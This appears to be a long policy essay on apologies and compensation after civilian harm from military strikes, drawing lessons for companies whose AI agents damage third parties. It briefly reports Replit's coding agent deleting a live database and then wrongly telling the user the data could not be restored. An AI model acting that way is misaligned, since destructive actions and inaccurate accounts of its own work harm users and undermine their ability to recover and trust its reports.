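For those 19 days the official account implied that Ahmadi was a terrorist. The admission cleared his name, which money could not have done, but it did not satisfy his relatives. His brother Emal, whose three-year-old daughter died, told the Associated Press that saying sorry was not enough and that the United States should find whoever was responsible. McKenzie had apologised at a press briefing, but a nephew told the news agency AFP that the Americans should come and apologise face to face.

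An air force review found an honest mistake and no breach of the law, and in December the Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone. Steven Kwon, who ran the aid organisation, asked how the military could kill ten people and hold no one accountable. The apology did not prevent an investigation, but the investigation did not produce what the family had asked for. The military probably would not have admitted anything so soon without the journalists.

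### Hawija: four years of secrecy

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in the Iraqi town of Hawija. The explosives inside caused a second, much larger blast that destroyed hundreds of buildings and killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch peace organisation PAX puts the toll at 85 or more in its article *Dutch Minister of Defense travels to Hawija to apologise*. The government kept its role secret until two Dutch news organisations revealed it in October 2019. In a debate in the lower house of parliament, the opposition MP Sadet Karabulut accused the government of telling MPs a "double lie".

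According to Just Security, survivors of the 2015 Hawija bombing spent years unsure who had bombed them, and once they knew, they repeatedly asked for an apology. The Dutch government instead offered to pay to rebuild homes, restore water and electricity and create jobs, but not to pay individuals, according to DutchNews' *Dutch set up independent inquiry into 2015 Hawija bombing* (2020).

The Lieber Institute reports that victims of the Dutch bombing of Hawija rejected the community money because they wanted an apology and compensation. DutchNews' *Dutch should apologise for Hawija bombings, compensate those affected* (2022) reports that researchers who interviewed people in the town warned that the lack of an apology was feeding anti-Western feeling. Rebuilding a water supply is useful, but it doesn't acknowledge the individual people who died.

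The government apologised in March 2025, almost ten years after the strike. In January 2026 the defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised to survivors in Iraq, as PAX and Ashor, an Iraqi aid group, had recommended. "Yes, we were late in dealing with this mistake," he said, according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026). He blamed inaccurate intelligence.

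Individual victims still received nothing. Brekelmans's successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, gave the reasons in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 19 May. She wrote that the government considers the strike lawful, and that the Netherlands is responsible but not liable for a lawful act of war. She also argued that paying individuals would lead victims of future lawful strikes to expect the same, and that after ten years it would be almost impossible to establish who had suffered what damage or to exclude former Islamic State sympathisers.

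The last argument is weak coming from a government that caused much of the delay. Ashor, PAX and Utrecht University had compiled files on victims, but the ministry had not examined them. In the Tweede Kamer, an MP asked how the ministry could judge evidence it had never requested. The government later said that the practical objections were not decisive, which leaves the legal argument and the fear of setting a precedent. Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reports that the ministry was still refusing individual compensation in late June. The apology confirmed who bombed the survivors, but they still do not know what they can expect as a result.

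### Mosul: an apology and an offer of payment

On 22 March 2016, Dutch aircraft bombed a building on the campus of the University of Mosul. The coalition believed it was an Islamic State headquarters, but it was probably housing. The bombs killed two men, four women and a child from two families, who had come back to move their belongings.

Airwars reported possible civilian deaths to the US military in 2017. The Americans judged the report "non credible" and did not pass it on to the Dutch, who learned of it from journalists in March 2023. The families then made a legal claim against the Dutch state, according to their lawyers, Prakken d’Oliveira. Dutch investigators visited the site and interviewed Iraqis.

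The minister announced the result on 25 March 2026 in a letter also published as the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026). She apologised for the "unforeseen consequences" of the attack and offered the families a voluntary payment. She wrote that the building was not a legitimate target given what is known now, but that the staff involved were not to blame because the information available in 2016 had supported the strike.

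This wording names the country that dropped the bombs, confirms that the dead were civilians and concedes that the building should not have been a target. It does not concede that anyone acted carelessly, although the intelligence was seven weeks old. The payment is also less like a condolence payment than the word "voluntary" suggests. An internal memo shows that officials at the Dutch Ministry of Defence planned to base the amount on the families' own statement of losses, including lost income and suffering.

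The ministry refused to respond to two people who were burned trying to rescue relatives. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* quotes the ministry's reasoning that the injuries were "not a direct result of the use of weapons" and that it could not verify them independently. One coalition member has apologized to the families, but the US military, asked to reconsider, upheld its "non credible" finding in September 2025 without explanation.

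The minister gave two reasons for treating Mosul differently from Hawija: the Mosul target was not legitimate, and the ministry could probably establish the losses there itself. The second reason is fair, because Mosul involved two families and Hawija a whole neighbourhood. The first matters in law, since there really were bombs near the homes destroyed in Hawija but no headquarters where the families in Mosul lost relatives. However, it makes payment depend on something the victims had no control over.

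### Condolence as a weapon

Critics of condolence payments think commanders designed them to serve the war. Gregory argues that their purpose was to win local support. The US Army published a *Commander's Guide to Money as a Weapons System*, and one officer described condolence payments as "a sort of a no-hard-feelings type of payment". In Gregory's view, commanders who made these payments treated the bereaved as a means to a military end and so continued to devalue them.

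The geographer Emily Gilbert, whose work Gregory discusses, argues that paying for civilian deaths without accepting liability presents them as unavoidable accidents and may encourage impunity. Gregory reproduces an American army purchase form from Baghdad on which a military lawyer recorded a woman's death as an expense, entering "death of wife" under supplies and services with a quantity of one.

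The objection that compensation displaces scrutiny is more serious than the objection that it is given for selfish reasons. Brigadier General Rich Gross told Gregory that he would "really strongly push back" on any claim that the military paid people off to avoid investigating war crimes. Defenders of compensation add that a family can pay for surgery with money given for selfish reasons, which is true but addresses only the objection about motive.

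The evidence on that point is mixed. In October 2015 an American aircraft shelled a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military first denied that the hospital was the target. It later explained the errors, disciplined 16 people and made condolence payments, and President Obama telephoned the charity's head to apologise. Acknowledgement can therefore accompany payment and discipline, although here the military was investigating itself.

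Evidence from Northern Ireland supports the critics. According to the Lieber Institute, Britain's Ministry of Defence settled bereaved families' claims in the 1970s partly so that soldiers would not have to testify. Families accepted a half or a third of what a court might have awarded, and many claims never reached the European Court of Human Rights. Later inquiries and inquests found several of the killings unjustified. Payment replaced accountability in these cases because the settlements ended the claims. An apology or payment that leaves the claim open does not have this effect.

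Human-rights lawyers also insist on investigation, which Simmons made a condition of amends. In the Lieber Institute's symposium, Luke Moffett defends redress based on harm instead of legal violation, but points to a rule in the 2022 American plan that an assessment of civilian harm must be able to lead to a formal report if credible information suggests a breach of the laws of war. This rule protects victims only if the people assessing harm are willing to report their colleagues. A company that runs agents would have the same difficulty, so it should at least preserve the agent trace when it pays, in case an outsider needs to examine it later.

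### What experiments show about apologies

In *Apologies and Legal Settlement* (2003), the psychologist and lawyer Jennifer Robbennolt tested how apologies affect settlements. She asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had hit and injured them, then offered them money. The offer was always the same, but the apology varied. Some people read that the cyclist had not apologised, while others read a partial apology, which expressed sympathy, or a full one, which also accepted responsibility.

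| Apology | Would accept | Would reject | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Partial | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Full | 73% | about 14% | about 14% |

With about 48 people in each group, the gap between a full and a partial apology is too large to attribute to chance. The gap between a partial apology and none is less certain. An expression of sympathy alone seems to have made people hesitate, perhaps because they wondered why the cyclist had not accepted responsibility.

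A second experiment, with 556 people, varied the injury and the evidence. Partial apologies did the most damage when the injury was severe or the cyclist was clearly at fault. An organisation therefore risks making matters worse if it writes "we regret any inconvenience" when it has logs of what its agent did.

These injuries were imagined, and the person responsible was a stranger on a bicycle rather than a company. *The Power of Apology* (2010), a field experiment by Johannes Abeler and colleagues, involved a real eBay seller and 632 dissatisfied customers. The seller asked them to withdraw a poor rating and offered each of them either an apology or a few euros. About 45 percent withdrew the rating after the apology, compared with 23 percent of those offered money. The apology was a standard message that blamed the manufacturer for a late delivery.

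Supporters of acknowledgement can cite both studies as evidence that people value an apology for itself. Critics can respond that the seller got what it wanted more cheaply by apologising than by paying, and did not have to accept any blame. Robbennolt measured willingness to settle, which is not the same as repair. An apology that leads someone to accept less than they lost has partly replaced their compensation. Lawyers may guard against this, because Robbennolt found in a later study that an apology tended to make claimants' lawyers aim for more money.

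### Laws that keep apologies out of court

Most American states have passed laws to make apologising less risky, but many of these laws protect only expressions of sympathy. In California, a court cannot treat an expression of sympathy for a person's pain, suffering or death in an accident as an admission of liability, but it can still consider an accompanying statement of fault. The law therefore encourages people to express sympathy without admitting fault, the kind of apology that did worst in Robbennolt's first experiment. It would probably not cover a letter about deleted booking files, since nobody was injured.

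Other places go further and protect admissions of fault. Colorado does this for health workers. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 covers apologies, including those that admit fault, in most civil matters, and prevents an apology from voiding the speaker's insurance. The insurance rule would matter to deployers because liability policies often forbid the customer to admit fault without the insurer's consent.

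In Robbennolt's second experiment, telling people that the law protected an apology made little difference to how they received it. This is evidence against the objection that such laws make apologies mean less by removing the legal risk. A more practical worry is that the law might also keep the facts out of court. If the travel company writes "we are sorry that our agent deleted your files", that letter may be the guesthouse's only proof. A good law would protect the apology but let the court use the account of what happened. Hong Kong's Apology Ordinance of 2017 generally protects both, though a judge can admit the facts in exceptional cases.

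Apology laws may not achieve what companies hope for. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that American apology laws did not substantially reduce claims against surgeons, and that other doctors became more likely to be sued. Some patients may have learned from the apology that they had grounds to sue. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise silence, but claims from people who would otherwise not have known about the harm are a good result for redress.

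### What followed 1,060 AI incidents

*What Comes After Harm?* provides the broadest evidence on how organisations respond when AI causes harm. It covers every complete entry made before December 2024 in AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and sorts the responses into four kinds. One incident could involve several kinds.

| Kind of response | What it includes | Share of incidents |
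|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Public outcry; statements by those responsible | 54% |
| Attribution | Investigations; lawsuits | 47% |
| Remedy | Penalties; compensation | 15% |
| Reform | Redesign; removal or discontinuation; new laws or policies | 28% |

The most common response, in 541 incidents, was a public statement by whoever was responsible. This category includes apologies, but also denials and excuses, such as when Tesla published a car's logs to suggest that the driver had caused a crash. The share of incidents in which anyone acknowledged harm in the sense used here must therefore be well below 54 percent.

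At most 43 percent of incidents involved remedy or reform, and the share is lower if any involved both. People harmed by a system they were not using, who are the closest match to third parties in agent cases, appear mainly as claimants, in 27 lawsuits. Only 29 percent of incidents involved action by more than one type of organisation or group, so a company's statement, a journalist's investigation and a regulator's fine seldom followed the same incident.

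The figures are approximate. A language model did most of the sorting and agreed with human reviewers on 87 percent of the actions they checked, so the rarer categories may contain errors. Public sources also miss private apologies. The researchers' first reading was less bleak. It found 671 incidents with some tangible result, including investigations that had consequences. Companies often face consequences beyond criticism, but the person harmed seldom receives anything from them.

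### Moral repair, and apologies written by machines

Reversing a harmful decision may not be enough. Wong and Rieder (2025), in *When Algorithms Fail*, discuss students in Bangladesh affected by the algorithm that Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used to set grades in 2020. Officials abandoned the algorithm after protests, but Wong and Rieder argue that it had lasting effects on students and teachers.

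They call for "moral repair", an idea from the philosopher Margaret Walker. It requires those responsible to answer for the harm, acknowledge it to the people affected and address it through measures such as compensation and apology. It also involves reaffirming the standards that the system broke, restoring people's confidence that others will respect them, giving people reason to hope that institutions deserve trust, and reconnecting the two sides. The first steps apply well to harm by agents, but reconnection is a weaker fit here because the guesthouse had no relationship with the travel company and may not want one.

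An AI agent can produce an apology in seconds. After deleting a live database, Replit's coding agent told the user that this was a catastrophic failure on its part. It also told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive later called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that chatbots cannot make real apologies. Apologizing means taking responsibility and committing to behave differently, which in their view requires beliefs, intentions and lasting relationships that chatbots lack. In one of their examples, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, then asked what the topic had been.

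Some philosophers think that language models may have something like beliefs, and many agents now keep a memory between tasks, so parts of this argument may weaken. A simpler reason, which does not depend on what agents are, is that an agent cannot pay compensation, change the deployer's safeguards or accept responsibility on the company's behalf. If the guesthouse receives only the agent's apology, it has not heard from anyone who could repair the harm.

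### What a deployer should say

Magnus and colleagues use a list of twelve features of a full apology by the philosopher Nick Smith. Some, such as sorrow and guilt, are hard to apply to a company. Others are practical, and the three military cases suggest several more. The travel company's message to the guesthouse should include:

1. **What happened, in plain terms.** "At 2.14 a.m. on 3 May our AI agent logged in to your server and deleted 412 files", not "an incident affected some data".
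2. **Who is responsible for responding.** The company can accept that its agent caused the loss, and that it must deal with the consequences, before anyone knows whether it was careless.
3. **An apology for the deletion itself.** Regret for "unforeseen consequences" invites the owner to ask who should have foreseen them.
4. **The company's position on fault.** It should admit carelessness, deny it with reasons, or give a date by which it will decide.
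5. **What it doesn't yet know.** The Pentagon would have done less damage in Kabul if it had said that it was still checking who was in the car.
6. **A question about the loss.** The owner knows which bookings mattered and whether repair, money or an explanation is most urgent.
7. **An offer of repair with no waiver attached.** The message should state that accepting help does not affect the right to sue, and that the company is keeping the agent trace.
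8. **What the company has changed,** with a promise to report back if the investigation finds more.
9. **The name of a person with authority to act.** That person should contact the guesthouse directly, before the company makes any public statement.

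## How much is paid, to whom, and with what effect

A company that wants to compensate a stranger has to decide how much to offer. Militaries have made that decision tens of thousands of times, and auditors and journalists have obtained enough of the records to calculate some averages. The records are less useful for setting fair amounts than for identifying mistakes that a company could easily repeat.

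### What militaries have paid

In Iraq, American commanders could normally pay up to $2,500 for a death. GAO's *Military Operations* (2007), an audit by the US Congress's spending watchdog, reports that in September 2004 they could pay up to $1,000 for a serious injury and $500 for damaged property. Two months later both limits rose to $2,500, the same as for a death, so a family that lost two people and a car could receive $7,500. From April 2006 a general could approve up to $10,000 in extraordinary circumstances. The scale for solatia in Afghanistan was lower, at about $2,336 for a death, $467 for a serious injury and $236 for a minor injury or damaged property.

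The Pentagon reported more than $29 million in condolence payments and about $1.9 million in solatia across the two countries from 2003 to 2006. It did not report how many people it had paid, so the average payment can't be calculated from these totals. In the same period it spent about $26 million settling roughly 21,450 claims for non-combat harm under the Foreign Claims Act.

Later records of condolence payments are more useful. The Intercept (2015) obtained a database of 953 payments in Afghanistan from fiscal years 2011 to 2013, which averaged $3,426 for a death and $1,557 for an injury. *An Examination of U.S. Military Payments to Civilians Harmed During Conflict* (Gluck, 2020) counts 1,580 payments from 2015 to 2019, worth just under $4.9 million. But Gluck's yearly figures, together with Hunke's for 2019, show that at least 700 of these were "hero payments" to the families of local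 soldiers and police killed by the enemy, not payments to people harmed by American forces.

After the American attack on the hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military paid $6,000 for each death and $3,000 for each serious injury, according to Gregory. It made more than 170 payments. If 42 were for deaths and 128 for injuries, they came to about $636,000. President Obama also offered $5.7 million to help rebuild the hospital, about nine times that total. A released payment file, Just Security's *Condolence Payments FY 2016* (2018), lists several injury payments of $3,503 each in Kunduz on 2 January 2016. The entries don't identify the incident, but if they concern the hospital, some injured people received slightly more than the $3,000 Gregory gives.

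*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) reports that Britain awarded £32 million across more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan. It also discusses the $61.8 million that the United States agreed to pay for shooting down Iran Air flight 655.

| Payments | Total | Divided by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Foreign Claims Act, Iraq and Afghanistan, 2003–2006 | $26 million | 21,450 claims | $1,200 |
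| US condolence payments, Afghanistan, 2011–2013 | $2.7 million | 953 payments | $2,800 |
| US ex gratia payments, Afghanistan and Iraq, 2015–2019 | $4.9 million | 1,580 payments | $3,100 |
| British awards, Iraq and Afghanistan | £32 million | 6,600 cases | £4,800 |
| Iran Air 655 settlement | $61.8 million | 290 deaths | $213,000 |

These averages are only roughly comparable, because one payment can cover a whole family and another only a few broken windows. The Iran Air figure assumes the settlement covered everyone on board, and would be higher if it covered fewer people.

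### Why the sums differ so much

The legal category of the harm explains part of the gap. Awards under the Foreign Claims Act take account of medical costs and lost earnings, whereas condolence payments are only a gesture. In Afghanistan, the United States paid $11,000 after an armoured vehicle ran over a six-year-old boy's legs, and $2,414 for a child who died in a combat operation. The Intercept found 18 payments that the army recorded as wrongful deaths under the Act. They averaged about $11,000, more than three times the average condolence payment for a death.

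Gregory describes a 2003 case in Iraq in which a helicopter crew mistook a man fishing on the Tigris for an insurgent and killed him. His family's claim for his death failed because the killing counted as combat, but they received $3,500 for his boat, which had drifted away and sunk because soldiers had not secured it.

Payments also depend on bargaining power. The families of the Iran Air passengers had a government that took their case to the International Court of Justice. Britain's Ministry of Defence paid £19.8 million to settle 326 cases from Iraq, an average of almost £61,000. Its "goodwill" payments in Afghanistan included £542 to the family of a girl who died in a fire started by a rocket. If those 326 cases are among the 6,600, they make up 5 percent of the cases and 62 percent of the money. The most likely explanation is that Iraqis could sue the ministry in English courts, so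 it had to offer close to what a judge might award.

In another set of Afghan records, The Intercept (2015) found a payment of $160,000 to replace a dozen commercial vehicles, or about $13,300 each. A payment of $156,720 for 22 people killed and 23 wounded came to about $3,500 per person. ProPublica's *Money as an Apology* reports $2,000 for a dead camel. Commanders could look up the cost of a truck but had only a customary token amount for a person, so the difference probably doesn't mean they thought a truck was worth four people. Most of the known harm from AI agents is to property and data, which often have a replacement cost, so a deployer would have little excuse for copying the token amounts.

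### How similar losses led to different payments

American rules allowed but did not require commanders to pay, and let them set the amount within limits. Adam Stump, a Pentagon spokesman, defended this discretion, saying that commanders best understood local customs and the circumstances, The Express Tribune reported. Differences in living costs and customs can hardly explain all the variation in the records. Gregory cites CIVIC's review of 1,630 condolence payments in Afghanistan. In 2012 the payment for a son's death was $5,000 in Uruzgan province, $2,451 in Nangarhar and $238 in Kandahar. In Helmand in 2013, a man received $973 for the death of his wife and a woman received $2,483 for the death of her husband. Just Security's *Condolence Payments FY 2015* (2018) lists death payments of $2,485 in Logar and $1,989 in neighbouring Paktiya on the same day.

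Some of these differences came from a shortage of money. Battalion commanders in Afghanistan often had only $25,000 available, and getting more was slow. Lawyers therefore refused good claims, told people to come back later, or paid less than the rules allowed. Jonathan Tracy, a former military lawyer who handled thousands of claims in Iraq, told Gregory that with unlimited money everyone would have received $2,500. Instead, Tracy paid the full amount to a widow with three children and probably less to a widower who could still work. That may have been the kindest use of a small budget, but a widower who didn't know the reason could easily conclude that the army thought less of his wife.

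Other people received nothing because the military had no record of what happened to them. Lawyers in Baghdad checked claims against a database of military engagements, but soldiers had left some engagements out and entered the wrong place or date for others. A review of 490 claims under the Foreign Claims Act found that lawyers dismissed credible witnesses and physical evidence because the incident was not in the database.

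The claims records were also poor. Douglas Dribben, a lawyer at the army's claims office, described the database to The Intercept as "Garbage In, Garbage Out". The army released a list of 5,766 claims from Afghanistan filed between 2003 and 2011. It had paid 1,671 and denied 753, which leaves 3,342, or 58 percent, without a clear outcome.

GAO found that the Pentagon did not count requests for condolence payments or refusals, so nobody can calculate how often commanders refused. The Pentagon also did not analyse why payments in Iraq fell from $21.5 million in the 2005 fiscal year to $7.3 million in 2006, with drops of 81 percent under the northern command and 42 percent in Baghdad. The fighting may have changed, or the new commanders may have been less generous. GAO's two recommendations, which the Pentagon adopted in 2007, dealt with how units classified and numbered payments and would not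 have revealed who went unpaid. A company could avoid this failure by recording every request, including those it refuses and why.

The requirement that recipients be friendly to the United States excluded some people because of where they lived. Gluck notes that the Pentagon's 2020 rules forbid payments that a hostile group might steal or tax. The ban is a sensible precaution against funding the enemy, but it can exclude families who live under such a group against their will.

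### Years with money and almost no payments

Although the Pentagon can spend up to $3 million a year on ex gratia payments, it made none in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022, according to Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments*. Asked about 2020, a spokesperson told The Intercept that "numerous factors" could affect a commander's decision.

There was no shortage of eligible people. In 2022 an advocacy project submitted requests for eight Mosul families harmed by two American strikes in 2016. The military had confirmed civilian harm from both strikes within months. One request concerned Hassan Aleiwi Muhammad Sultan, who was ten at the time of the first strike and now uses a wheelchair. All eight families were still waiting in April 2024. That November, CIVIC (2024) and its partners asked the defence secretary to pay at least the people whose harm the department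 had confirmed and whom advocates could reach.

The Department of Defense reported that it was considering payments for two incidents in 2024. It had also tried, through a charity, to offer money to families after a strike in Iraq in December 2023, but each family said it wanted no further contact. Some money therefore goes unspent because victims' families do not want contact. Other victims wanted an answer and did not get one. The Intercept (2024) describes a 2018 strike in Somalia as a clear-cut case in which the military still had not paid. The military had acknowledged killing a woman and a child, and in 2025 it accepted that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

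The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* accepts that three American strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. Officials decided after each strike that a payment was not appropriate, and the department does not explain why. Paying $5,000 for each of the 396 people would have cost $1.98 million, well within the annual budget. Officials may have feared that the Houthis, the armed group the United States was bombing, would take the money. More people may also have a claim, since The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) cites an outside count of at least 238 deaths in the campaign, and the military was still assessing 15 other incidents.

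### What the payments achieved

Two studies by political scientists test whether helping harmed civilians reduces later attacks. In *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020), Daniel Silverman used American military data on condolence payments in Iraq and found that higher payments were associated with less insurgent violence. The main difficulty is that commanders chose where to pay and may have paid more readily in places that were already becoming safer, which would make the payments look more effective than they were.

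Jason Lyall's *Civilian Casualties, Humanitarian Aid, and Insurgent Violence in Civil Wars* (2019) has a stronger design. It compares incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan after which an American aid programme helped the victims with incidents after which it did not. Lyall argues that whether victims received help was close to random, so the incidents without aid show roughly what would have happened had the programme not helped. The Taliban attacked international forces less often where victims received help. However, aid was not randomly assigned, and something that affected its delivery, such as a dangerous road, might also have affected the number of attacks. The programme also gave goods and services, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of cash.

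Neither study measures whether victims were fully compensated. A family might stop helping insurgents because it received $2,500 and still be unable to pay for an operation. Fewer attacks benefit both an army and the people living nearby. But the nearest equivalent for a company would be fewer complaints or lawsuits, which it can achieve by paying people just enough to keep quiet.

There is much less evidence about the recipients. Wexler and Robbennolt wrote in 2017 that nobody had systematically evaluated the common claim that payments recognise victims' dignity, win local support and help the troops. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of their work, there was also little research on how people in the affected countries react to condolence payments. A company could cheaply start collecting this evidence by asking recipients, six months after a payment, what it had covered and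 what they still had to pay for themselves.

### Three ways to set an award

Suppose an AI agent deletes customers' files from a small web-hosting company's server, and 1,000 customers lose $326,000 in total. Nine hundred have hobby sites and lose $40 each, the cost of replacing a few pages. Ninety are small traders who lose $1,000 each ($700 to rebuild their sites and $300 in missed sales). Ten are larger businesses that lose $20,000 each ($5,000 to rebuild their sites and $15,000 in missed sales).

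With a fixed tariff, the deployer could pay everyone the average loss of $326. Nobody would have to prove anything, and sending money to a list of customers might cost $10 a person. But the hobbyists would receive eight times what they lost, while the larger businesses would receive less than 2 percent of their losses. About 79 percent of the money would go to people in excess of their losses. The hospital payments in Kunduz used two fixed rates. This was quick and treated each death alike, but it ignored how many people had depended on the person who died.

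Individual assessment would match each payment to the loss, but if checking a claim costs $400, checking all 1,000 would cost $400,000, more than the total losses. In practice, few people would fill in forms to recover $40. If 45 hobbyists, 60 traders and all ten businesses claimed, the deployer would spend $46,000 on checks and pay them $261,800 in full compensation, while the other 885 people would get nothing.

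Assessment can also reproduce unfairness in the losses it measures. Dribben explained that the army would pay more for the death of a 28-year-old doctor than for that of a four-year-old child, and in Afghanistan probably much less for a young girl than for a young boy. In the hosting example, a business would receive far more than a charity whose website mattered just as much to its users.

The deployer could repair the damage in kind by paying the host $15,000 to restore a backup. The hobbyists would get back everything they had lost, and the others would get back their sites but not their missed sales. This works only if a recent backup exists and the host restores it before people have paid to rebuild their sites. American aid programmes in Iraq and Afghanistan also gave help in kind, such as medical care, household goods and job training. In 2019 Congress gave the Afghan programme $10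 million, about six and a half times what the Pentagon itself paid out that year.

The deployer would do best to combine measures, for example by restoring the backup, sending each trader a flat $300 for missed sales, and assessing losses only for the ten larger businesses.

| Method | Each of 900 hobbyists (lost $40) | Each of 90 traders (lost $1,000) | Each of 10 businesses (lost $20,000) | Cash paid | Administration and repair |
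|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tariff | $326 | $326 | $326 | $326,000 | $10,000 |
| Individual assessment | $40 for 45 people; nothing for 855 | $1,000 for 60 people; nothing for 30 | $20,000 | $261,800 | $46,000 |
| Repair in kind | Files worth $40 | Files worth $700 | Files worth $5,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Repair, then payment | Files worth $40 | Files worth $700 and $300 | Files worth $5,000 and $15,000 | $177,000 | $19,900 |

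The combination costs $196,900 in all, compared with $336,000 for the tariff and $307,800 for individual assessment, and everyone recovers their full loss. The invented figures make it look better than it would in practice, since real traders would not all lose exactly $300 in sales. The deployer should let anyone who thinks the flat sum is too low ask for an assessment. It would also need another plan for files missing from the backup.

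### Harm that is hard to price

When an agent exposes personal data, the main loss may come years later or not at all. Suppose it copies 1,000 people's identity documents, which gives each person a 1 percent chance of losing $3,000 to fraud. The expected loss is $30 a person. If the deployer pays everyone $30, about ten people will lose $3,000 and receive only $30. A promise to cover actual losses would cost about the same, and the money would go to the people who were defrauded. Those people would struggle to prove that a fraud came from this leak and not another, so the deployer should accept their claims for any fraud that used the type of document its agent copied.

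Some data exposures hurt people without leading to fraud. If an agent reveals someone's medical diagnosis to their employer, there may be no bill to submit, and any sum the deployer chooses will be partly arbitrary. A published tariff at least stops the deployer from paying more to the people who complain most.

Lost time is easier to price, but using each person's wages would give a lawyer far more than a pensioner for the same lost hours. A flat rate of $25 an hour avoids this and requires no payslips. If each of the 900 hobbyists spent two hours finding out what happened and checking their restored files, they would receive $50 each, or $45,000 in total. That is more than the $36,000 their files were worth, so a deployer that counts only property could miss the larger part of the harm.

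Payment is least effective when the harm is to someone's reputation. If an agent wrongly tells suppliers that a trader is bankrupt, the trader may be able to prove that some orders were cancelled, but not that others were never placed. The trader first needs the suppliers to know that the claim was false, so the deployer should send a correction under its own name to everyone the agent contacted. The agent trace should show who they were.

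## Do voluntary systems last?

A deployer could adopt all of these measures and drop them a year later because it has a new chief executive or needs to save money. This would be worst for people whose losses appear slowly, such as those whose identity documents an agent copied. The American military's civilian-harm system is a good test of how well such promises survive a change of leadership, because it grew for years with its leaders' support and then lost that support when the leaders changed.

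### From separate habits to a written policy

During most of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, each American command tracked and responded to civilian harm in its own way. In 2018 Congress required the Pentagon to adopt a single policy and put a senior civilian official in charge of it. The Pentagon issued that policy, the 2023 instruction, five years later. In the meantime, press investigations of strikes in Afghanistan and Syria led Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin to order the August 2022 action plan.

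The plan had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, and a deadline of September 2025. Besides a range of responses for victims, it covered targeting, training, investigations, work with allies and a shared database of civilian harm. One objective was a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train and advise the commands, and Congress made the center a legal requirement later in 2022.

By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to research by CIVIC described in Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*. Some basic practices were only just beginning. In November 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, presented a case study of its first interview under the new system with a person its operations had harmed. That detail comes from the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian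 Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). (The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

### How the system shrank without a decision

In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, published an evaluation of the plan. The Pentagon had fully implemented none of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline. By February 2025 it had mostly completed seven and partly completed the other four, though an appendix to the evaluation lists six and five, respectively.

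Some of the delay came before the change of administration. At least 14 parts of the department struggled to hire qualified staff, and the committee in charge did not settle which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. Testers had also found the database unusable.

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed that the new defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, eliminate or greatly reduce the Center. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the instruction. In March, as Ismay and Khan reported, staff at the Pentagon's civilian-harm policy office learned that their office and the Center would both close.

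Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but the proposals alone had already weakened the civilian-harm programme considerably. An official at one command told the DoD Inspector General that it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. Another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change. A company could lose its redress programme in the same way if managers stop filling posts once they hear that a new chief executive dislikes it.

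| Part of the system | What it rested on | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center | A 2022 law | About 40 staff in January 2025, nine by September |
| 2023 instruction | A 2018 law requiring a policy | Still in force, with a review due by the end of 2026 |
| Action plan | The defence secretary's order | Work stalled from early 2025 |
| Steering committee | The action plan | No meetings from January to September 2025 |
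| Harm database | The action plan and the Army's budget | The Army stopped funding it before delivery |
| Central Command's civilian-harm team | The action plan and the instruction | About ten staff, then one |

The Center's staffing figures come from the Department of War, which calls the cut "approximately two thirds", although a fall from 40 to nine is a cut of more than three quarters.

The parts required by law survived, at least in name. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the Center, but a year later the law was still in force. Congress also provided $11.6 million for civilian-harm work in fiscal year 2026, although the Pentagon had asked for cuts. That was about 16 percent of the $72.8 million the Pentagon had once estimated it needed. CIVIC could not establish whether the money was spent for its intended purpose.

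### The administration's reasons

Officials said the cuts would let commanders focus more on "lethality", according to the Daily Herald. An Army official quoted in *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) described folding the Center into other offices as streamlining. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wrote to the DoD Inspector General that the Center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities.

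An elected government is entitled to change military policy, and a new office with 133 tasks to coordinate may well have contained some waste. But officials on the Joint Staff and at the commands warned that the cuts would also endanger American troops and missions, partly because striking the wrong target wastes weapons. The argument about lethality also has little bearing on redress, because telling a family what happened or paying for surgery does not slow the next strike.

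### The detention centre in Yemen and the school in Minab

During the American bombing campaign in Yemen in spring 2025, a strike on a migrant detention centre killed and injured dozens of civilians. The Saudi-led coalition had bombed the same complex a few years earlier with an American weapon, so the United States had reason to know who might be inside. On 10 August 2026, Thompson and colleagues wrote that the military had still not released its promised assessments and nobody knew whether the victims would receive amends.

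In its casualty report for 2025, the department admits that three strikes in Yemen killed civilians but rules out payment. The strike on the detention centre may be one of them. If so, the survivors have no explanation for either the admission or the refusal to pay.

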